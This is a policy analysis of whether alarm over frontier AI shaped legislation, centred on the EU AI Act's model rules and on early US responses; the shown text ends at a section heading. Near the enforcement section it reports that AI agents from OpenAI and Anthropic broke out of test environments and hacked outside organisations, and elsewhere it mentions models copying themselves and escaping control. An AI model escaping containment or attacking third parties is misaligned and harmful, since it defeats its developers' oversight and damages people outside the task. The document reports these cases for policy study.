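# Did public alarm over frontier AI strengthen or weaken AI legislation?

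## What counts as alarm, and what counts as stronger law

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and usually among the most expensive to train. A few companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before 2023, lawmakers had written almost nothing about these models as a class. Since then, scientists, company heads, officials and journalists have issued waves of warnings, or "capability alarms," about what the models can do or may soon do. Governments have responded with statutes, vetoes, executive orders, summits and voluntary deals.

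Campaigners credit these alarms with getting governments to act at all, while some critics think they backfired. Most of the evidence comes from eight episodes in Europe, Britain and the United States between 2021 and December 2026. Comparing them requires a fixed definition of "stronger" and a way to tell whether alarm affected the result.

### The first wave, November 2022 to May 2023

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a free research preview, with a caution that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users by January, two months after launch, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. In March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4* announcement, it passed a simulated bar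 exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Some of the alarm came from OpenAI itself, which said that more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, had tested the model, and that its extra abilities created new kinds of risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, was the first large organised response. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The signatories called on all labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols under outside audit. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked lawmakers for measures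 that get less attention than the pause: a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week later, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The total passed 30,000 by September. But the number is a poor measure of agreement with the programme. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the text after consulting a few experts, that the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and that some of them had reservations. Pranksters also added false names after the letter leaked early.

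The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed. No Meta leaders had signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

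O'Brien compared the two texts for the Associated Press. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause, but two months later senior people at all three companies signed the extinction statement. The statement contained no specific remedy, although some signatories, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, separately proposed an international regulator modelled on the UN nuclear agency. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, had kept the text to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign it. The companies probably changed their position because the pause would have meant losing six months of training, while the statement required nothing of them.

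Some critics thought that AI makers who warned of extinction were advertising their products and drawing attention away from rules for present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had already responded to the pause letter by calling for a focus on concrete, near-term risks (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024, *Setting the AI Agenda*). Two years before the letter, Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that if experts quarrelled over this split, policymakers might start to treat them as a set of interest groups and give all of them less weight.

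### From attention to law

The standard account of how attention turns into policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people in US health care and transport policy. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his framework as three streams: problems, policy proposals and politics. The streams mostly run separately, but occasionally they come together, and for a short time an advocate can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians have a reason to deal with. Kingdon called this a policy window. Most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem faster than officials can work out a solution from scratch. The account implies that the same alarm should have more effect where a bill already exists than where drafting has yet to start.

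A focusing event can open a window. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, gave the term its usual definition in the 1990s in his work on disasters. Such an event is sudden and rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm may follow, and policymakers learn of it at about the same time as the public. According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, focusing events can mobilise people to fix the policy failures they expose, but their effects vary over time and across policy fields.

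A capability alarm does not fit this definition well. AI had caused no disaster by the spring of 2023, and Hendrycks told the Associated Press that nobody thought ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed the danger in question; he wanted action before it arrived. Unlike a hurricane, which leaves damage that opponents of regulation cannot deny, a warning about future models depends on the credibility of the people who give it. Opponents can attack that credibility, as the charge of hype shows. The closer an alarm comes to a demonstration, such as a model breaking into a computer network, the more it resembles the events Birkland studied.

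Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes why governments take up an issue from why they adopt a particular policy. The first wave plainly put frontier AI on the agenda, but its effect on adoption is disputed.

### Stricter rules, backlash and self-regulation

Campaigners hope alarm will lead to stricter rules, meaning lawmakers create binding duties where none existed or toughen a draft they are already considering. In a backlash, alarm instead mobilizes opponents, who defeat a bill, repeal a rule or push for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

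Self-regulation is harder to classify. Companies may respond to alarm with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that aren't legally binding, or with safety frameworks, which are written policies on the dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a risk threshold. These measures can reduce the pressure on lawmakers, who then do nothing. They can also make a later law easier to pass, because a company that already publishes a safety policy will struggle to argue that publishing one is impossible.

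Any verdict on whether alarm strengthened or weakened AI law needs a date, because the outcome of a single episode can change. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An observer judging the response to this first wave of alarm would have found self-regulation in August 2023, stricter rules in 2024, and the binding requirements gone by February 2025.

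### A yardstick for strength

Five questions make it possible to compare a European regulation with a Californian statute or a summit declaration.

- **Is the rule binding?** A statute binds until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without Congress. A summit declaration or a company's promise creates no legal duty.
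- **Whom does it cover?** Some rules reach every developer, others only a handful of very large ones.
- **What must they do?** Publishing a safety policy is a lighter duty than handing test results to the government, and holding back a dangerous model is heavier than either.
- **Who enforces it, and with what penalty?** A duty with no agency or fine behind it depends on goodwill.
- **Is it still in force?** The date that counts is December 2026.

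A law can become stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Lawmakers sometimes win support for a binding rule by covering fewer companies, and no formula settles whether the result is stronger overall. The answer also depends on what the law is compared with. A modest statute is stronger than no statute but weaker than the ambitious bill it replaced, so both comparisons are worth making. Neither comparison measures safety, because a company may well do more under its own promise than a timid regulator would require.

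### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold to decide which frontier models a law covers. Training compute is the total number of calculations a computer performs to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need some 53,000 of them running for a week to reach that threshold. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was ten times higher, at 10^26. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so a factor of ten amounted to only roughly twenty months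 of growth.

Lawmakers worry about dangerous capabilities, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate compute before training begins. The figure is easy to calculate, a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it has tracked capability reasonably well. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. The Future of Life Institute had suggested the same measure in March 2023, when people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Its staff replied that computation was a good proxy and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

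The main weakness is that compute is a crude stand-in for risk and gets cruder with time. Better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Heim and Koessler would still count only the main run, partly because small developers fine-tune models repeatedly and nobody could keep re-measuring them. The EU's lawmakers indicated in the Act's preamble that later training counts too, so two regulators could arrive at different figures for the same model.

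But as computation gets cheaper, smaller developers with fairly harmless models cross the threshold, which is an argument for raising it. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler think this argument misunderstands the purpose of a threshold. They want to use it as a first filter to determine who must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine what precautions a company must take. Either way, a law with a fixed threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone amending it.

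### Four tests of cause

A warning can have shaped a law only if it came before lawmakers finished the text, but coming first is weak evidence that it did. The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (September 2023) listed what had happened since the letter: the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. These events also followed ChatGPT's first 100 million users, and the EU had published its draft law two years before the letter. In the same release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, noted that no new laws had passed.

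The wording of a law is better evidence. If lawmakers adopt an idea that only the people raising the alarm were promoting, the alarm probably helped it get there. The pause letter's signatories wanted officials to track highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power. Seven months later, Executive Order 14110 closely matched this with reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for computing clusters above a set capacity. But the institute that published the letter also wanted companies to need a licence before deploying powerful systems, which the order did not require. AI governance researchers were also promoting compute-based rules in 2023, so the letter's drafters and the order's may have drawn on the same people.

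Testimony is a third source. Participants can explain what moved them, but their motives can make their accounts less reliable. When the institute claims that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", it is describing its own success. A legislator who names a particular warning as the reason for a bill is a better witness. A witness who speaks against their own interest is better still, such as an opponent of regulation who admits that a warning forced a concession, or a campaigner who admits that a warning lost votes.

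Other explanations remain, and for 2023 the hardest to rule out is ChatGPT. It reached 100 million people in two months, which would have drawn legislators' attention even if nobody had signed a warning, and it also prompted the warnings. Specific incidents had driven rules before ChatGPT. Stix and Maas cite discrimination by an algorithm in British visa decisions, and laws on AI in job interviews and on chatbots that pass for people. None of these depended on fear of extinction.

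Sweden is weak evidence against the idea that public debate leads to law. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14, and from 2022 the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks. The Swedish parliament stayed fairly quiet throughout, and the binding law came from the EU. The sample is small and the findings are preliminary, but in Sweden, at least, the people raising the alarm were mostly not the ones writing the law.

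Lobbying, elections and competition with China are also possible explanations, and they complicate claims that alarm caused a backlash as much as claims that it succeeded. American presidents routinely cancel executive orders signed by a predecessor from the other party, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order is, taken alone, weak evidence that the warnings of 2023 provoked a backlash.

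## The EU AI Act and the rules for foundation models, 2021–2026

When the first wave of alarm arrived, the EU already had a general AI bill before its legislature, while Britain and the United States had none. If Kingdon is right that attention has the most effect where a proposal is already waiting, the effect should be easiest to find in the EU. The bill's dated drafts also show what lawmakers had written before ChatGPT and what they added or dropped afterwards.

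The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament each amend the proposal, and all three then negotiate a final version in closed meetings called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months.

### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most AI almost untouched. It had no rules for general-purpose models. If a company built a recruitment tool on a large language model, the duties would have fallen on that company and not on the one that trained the model.

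Governments noticed the gap within months. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes three successive attempts to deal with it. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a confirming that general-purpose AI fell under the Act only when someone put it to a use that the Act covered. France, in early 2022, wanted certain duties to apply to any general-purpose system that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech government then proposed that such systems meet every high-risk requirement.

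The Council settled its position just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Member governments agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI but left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Members of the European Parliament had been arguing about the same systems since the summer of 2022.

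So the idea that the Act should cover general-purpose AI did not come from the warnings of 2023. But the 2022 drafts covered a model only because of its possible risky uses. None of them singled out the most capable models or treated the model itself as a source of danger.

### The MEPs' letter of April 2023

By March 2023 the two MEPs steering the bill through Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed to class as high-risk any AI system that could write complex texts without human oversight. ChatGPT was the obvious target. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that carried no risk.

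On 17 April, less than four weeks after the pause letter, twelve MEPs published a reply, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. All twelve, including Benifei, Tudorache and Voss, had formal roles in drafting Parliament's text, and they came from five party groups, from the Greens to the national conservatives. They wrote that the Act covered specific high-risk uses and needed a complementary set of rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that AI needed significant political attention. They disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" without specifying which. They promised that the Act would contain "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global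 summit on AI.

This is the best written evidence that a public warning changed the AI Act. The people drafting the Act named the warning, endorsed part of it and committed to a specific addition, which Parliament adopted two months later.

It supports a narrower claim than campaigners might like, though. The MEPs said that the public's sudden access to powerful AI and the speed at which it was improving had prompted them "to pause and reflect", and they mentioned the pause letter only afterwards. They endorsed the letter's call for attention to AI, but did not adopt the moratorium, dedicated regulator or tracking of computing power that its signatories wanted. Benifei and Tudorache had already proposed a high-risk label, which was tougher in one respect because it would have brought the Act's full set of duties.

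Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with the promised rules for foundation models in a new Article 28b. MEPs took the term "foundation model" from researchers at Stanford University; the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. Whatever a model's use, its provider would have had to show the authorities that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

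The pause letter had little influence on that list of risks, which is closer to what critics such as Timnit Gebru wanted lawmakers to look at. Article 28b's reference to independent experts resembles the letter's call for outside audits, but negotiators had been arguing over external reviewers since the 2021 proposal.

Corporate Europe Observatory instead attributes the new article to lobbying. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, more than in any other month that year, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Parliament then dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default and created the separate, lighter category. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights complained that the result was "much less broad than the previous work on general-purpose systems". On this reading, the MEPs' letter marks a retreat from stricter rules.

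Both accounts can be true. ChatGPT made MEPs want rules, and opposition from companies and conservatives probably defeated the high-risk label. The pause letter seems to have helped a wide group of parties agree on a replacement. Voss's signature is the main evidence for this, because he had opposed the March proposal and then promised rules for the models themselves.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the November breakdown

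Parliament's vote opened the trilogues, and the companies turned to the Commission and the national governments. Sam Altman toured European capitals around the time he signed the extinction statement. He warned that OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but later withdrew the threat. In September, Google told governments that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked them to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

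Two small European companies had more effect. Mistral, a French start-up, was only months old. Its adviser and lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. That year he told a conference in New York that Europe needed more regulation, but in 2023 he wrote that the foundation model rules would in practice prohibit European language models, and he helped organise a letter of protest from 150 companies. Mistral's leaders dined with President Macron, as did Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) quotes Polu as saying afterwards that he had said something one week and the head of state had made an announcement based on it the next.

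In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. The central demand in its lobbying papers was that the law regulate applications of AI and leave models alone. Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group with its own position on this lobbying, but the meetings and the papers are on record.

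The talks had been going fairly well. On 24 October the negotiators moved towards tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models, and Parliament gave up its plan to put the same rules on every foundation model. The top tier would have fallen mostly on companies from outside Europe, which ought to have suited Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But both opposed it, arguing that any such regulation would slow them down while they were trying to catch up.

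On 10 November, at a technical meeting, France, Germany and Italy came out against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's team left two hours early. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on that day he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". Five days later he thought it was about even. The three countries needed just one more government to block the law. The Council can adopt a law only with the support of governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population, and these three represent nearly half of it.

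France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" as their alternative in a joint paper that reached the press on 19 and 20 November 2023. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), there would be no sanctions at first. Governments would set up a penalty regime only after companies had systematically broken the codes and officials had analysed the failures. Silicon UK reports that the three governments argued that the danger came from how people use AI, not from the technology. An unnamed parliamentary official called the paper a declaration of war.

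By 21 November there were three texts in play.

| Text | Every foundation model | The most powerful models | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain's draft as Council chair, 5 November | Technical documentation on performance and limits; proof of compliance with copyright law | Entry in a public EU database, assessment of systemic risks, audits | Which models count. Governments wanted the Commission to decide within 18 months; Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act |
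| France, Germany and Italy, 19–20 November | Codes of conduct; a "model card" that explains what the model does and where it falls short | Nothing extra | Sanctions, until companies had repeatedly broken the codes |
| The Commission's compromise, 19 November | Model cards; non-binding codes of practice | Extra monitoring duties for models with "systemic risk", measured at first by computing power | Sanctions |

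The three governments were reacting more to Parliament's rules than to the warnings behind them. In the paper, they argued about where the danger lay and, above all, who would bear the cost, without disputing that advanced models might become dangerous. Jascha Bareis blamed alarm for a different reason in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), arguing that technology leaders had used an "alarmist and messianic" story about ChatGPT to make their products look indispensable and to hurry regulators along. If that was the plan, it did not obviously work, because Parliament responded with a set of duties for those same companies.

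### What Altman's removal did

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, two days before the three-country paper came out. Supporters of binding rules immediately used the news to argue their case. Benifei told Reuters that the affair showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (*Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, drew the same lesson, and Gary Marcus begged EU negotiators on X not to gut the Act. A commentary by the think tank CEPA suggested that the episode might derail the three countries' campaign. France's digital minister, however, invited Altman and his team to France.

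The argument was a good one, because the three governments were proposing to trust companies just as the best-known one was in chaos, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind. Reuters quoted nobody who had changed sides, and the people who cited the affair already favoured strict rules. Ten days after Altman's dismissal, when he was already back in his job, negotiators ended another meeting with no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

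On 28 November a group of experts opposed the paper in a letter to the German government, warning that dropping foundation models would leave "a weakened or failed AI Act" that people would come to regard as a "historic failure". Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued in TIME that lawmakers must not give in, because binding rules would make companies check their models before release rather than after something had gone wrong. Unlike the pause letter, these warnings defended a specific clause against a specific proposal while governments were deciding on it. It is not known whether they changed a vote in Berlin. Time pressure may have had as much influence, since Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and both Tudorache and Zenner treated 6 December as the day that would decide whether the Act passed in time.

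### The December deal and the two tiers

Negotiators met on 6 December 2023. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that after 22 hours they had agreed in principle on foundation models but were still divided over police use of AI. They agreed on the full Act on 8 December. The final text, published in July 2024, uses the Commission's term, "general-purpose AI model", and sets two tiers of rules for these models.

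Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattack. A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk, for instance because of how many people use them.

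Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for the big developers. The deal dropped most of the binding obligations in Parliament's text, including the fundamental rights checks, and left only transparency rules for ordinary models. The two start-ups seemed to agree. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a lot of work had "led to significant improvements on the finish line". Andrulis was crediting the lobbying with results, and the timing of the changes supports him, although companies that have just lost a fight may pretend to be content.

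Still, the three governments had wanted no statutory duties for models and no penalties at the start. The Act includes both duties and penalties, though companies did not face fines until August 2026. The governments did win a narrower scope. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Sinan Arda's *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) criticised that threshold as too high. The concession has since shrunk. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that put more than 30 models above the threshold by May 2026.

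The final wording also covers risks that were missing from Parliament's 2023 draft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the large-scale harms that the top tier is meant to address: AI that contributes to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, escapes human control, aids cyberattacks, manipulates people or endangers their fundamental rights. Article 28b of the draft plainly covered only the last of these. The people who signed the extinction statement talk about loss of control and weapons risks, and according to the Act's preamble, "international approaches" identified these risks. Between June and December 2023 those approaches included Biden's executive order, Britain's AI summit and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. Benifei said in November that the EU was watching all three.

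The compute threshold may have reached the Act the same way. The Commission put computing power into its compromise text three weeks after Biden's order had used it to decide which developers must report to the government. So the alarm of spring 2023 probably influenced the Act more through foreign governments in the autumn than through the MEPs' letter in April. This is an inference from dates and wording, and EU officials may well have chosen compute on their own, since it was the most practical measure available.

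### The Code of Practice and the simplification package

The Act's duties for models are short and general. A company that must "assess and mitigate" systemic risk needs to know what would satisfy the regulator, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, was meant to tell it. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and campaigners. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

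Signing the Code is voluntary, as it would have been under the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, but the underlying duties bind companies whether they sign or not. The Code's legal value is modest. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, explains that only official European standards give a company a presumption that it complies. The Commission recommends the Code as a comparable tool but, as of that update, had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

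Both sides attacked the Code while it was in draft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Corporate Europe Observatory and its allies said big technology companies had pressed the Commission to dilute it, and that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter against it. In the weeks before the final version, dozens of European start-ups published an open letter demanding a pause in the Act's enforcement. According to BeBeez, Mistral's founders joined a second letter, from a coalition of 60 European companies. Mistral had found the Act manageable in early 2024, but by mid-2025 it was protesting again, shortly before it signed the Code.

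The Commission gave way in part on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the package took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

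The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Officials said the delay was needed because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies needed. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks that the Act overregulates, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time.

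The package left the model rules intact. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stressed that it neither suspended the Act nor deregulated AI wholesale. It also made some of the rules firmer. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so one regulator oversees both the model and a chatbot the company builds on it. Lawmakers also banned tools that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

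The older part of the Act, which regulates uses of AI, was delayed by more than a year, while the model rules, which lawmakers added after ChatGPT, stayed on schedule. Practical differences between the two sets of rules explain this about as well as continuing alarm about frontier models does. The model rules cover a few dozen models, most of them from large American companies, and do not depend on the missing standards. The older part's high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses.

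### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could only talk to companies until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

During the year in which it had no enforcement powers, the Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's model Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments in spring 2026. The company agreed to share it that June. A company that refuses such a request now risks a fine for the refusal alone, a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such fines also carry a diplomatic risk, since President Trump threatened the EU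 with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July.

The first test of the Commission's powers came almost as soon as they took effect. In July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. By 31 July Commission officials were in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to some developers, without naming them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches and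 whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources said on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

The case depends on whether the Act covers the two incidents, since it exempts research activities and both took place during testing. According to the same sources, the Commission may argue that a breakout during internal research can still show that a company failed to assess its risks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers doubt this argument. In 2023, Microsoft had asked governments to exclude models that were not on the market from the Act. If the companies won on this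 point, it would expose a serious gap, because the danger that most worries researchers, a model that acts against its developers' wishes, can appear before the model is sold.

The incidents were much closer to Birkland's focusing events than the warnings of 2023 had been. But the EU could respond without a new law, because existing law already required risk assessment and a regulator had new powers to ask questions. Both the requirement and the powers grew out of the fights of 2023.

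### How strong the model rules are

The model rules do well on the first of the yardstick's five questions because they are binding law. They cover every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and put most of the work on the top tier. The duties are moderate. A developer must test its strongest models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need the pre-release licence that the Future of Life Institute had wanted.

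Enforcement is the weakest point so far. The AI Office, which supervises some of the richest companies in the world, has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The rules are in force, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal case against a model provider.

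The Act's final rules for foundation models are clearly stronger than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had none. They are narrower than Parliament's Article 28b, since most foundation models now have only transparency and copyright duties, but more explicit about catastrophic risk. The comparison with the Council's 2022 text is the least certain and probably the most useful, because that text comes closest to what the EU would have passed without the alarm. It would have put high-risk duties on a much larger set of systems, but it left the details for the Commission to work out later, and the duties would have depended on the same high-risk regime that the EU has now postponed to December 2027. Under that text, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had no obligations as model developers for the AI Office to enforce in the autumn of 2026.

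## Biden's voluntary commitments and executive order, 2023–2025

When public alarm over AI reached Washington in 2023, Congress had no AI bill to amend and the Biden administration had issued only advice. Its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, dealt mainly with privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, offered a voluntary risk framework. Without new legislation, Biden could still ask companies for promises and use powers that older statutes gave him.

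### The May meeting and Altman's request for a licence

On 4 May 2023, six weeks after the pause letter, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House readout (2023), President Biden dropped by and told them they had to make sure their products were safe before release. The executives committed only to further talks. The officials listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and Harris (2023) named much the same ones in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. The officials' list did not include loss of human control, one of the pause letter's themes.

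Twelve days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee and asked for stricter rules than Congress has passed since. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman replied that computing power would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the line by capability, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

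Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. The law firm Pillsbury listed him with the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed creating an agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, much as France, Germany and Italy would argue in Brussels that November.

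The senators explained their interest mostly by pointing to ChatGPT and to Congress's record on social media. Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness." Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, said Congress had failed to act on social media in time and now faced the same choice. But he also told Altman he had been invited because of his willingness to call attention to the dangers, so warnings did affect who got to speak.

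They shaped the senators' own fears less. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was.

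### The promises of July 2023

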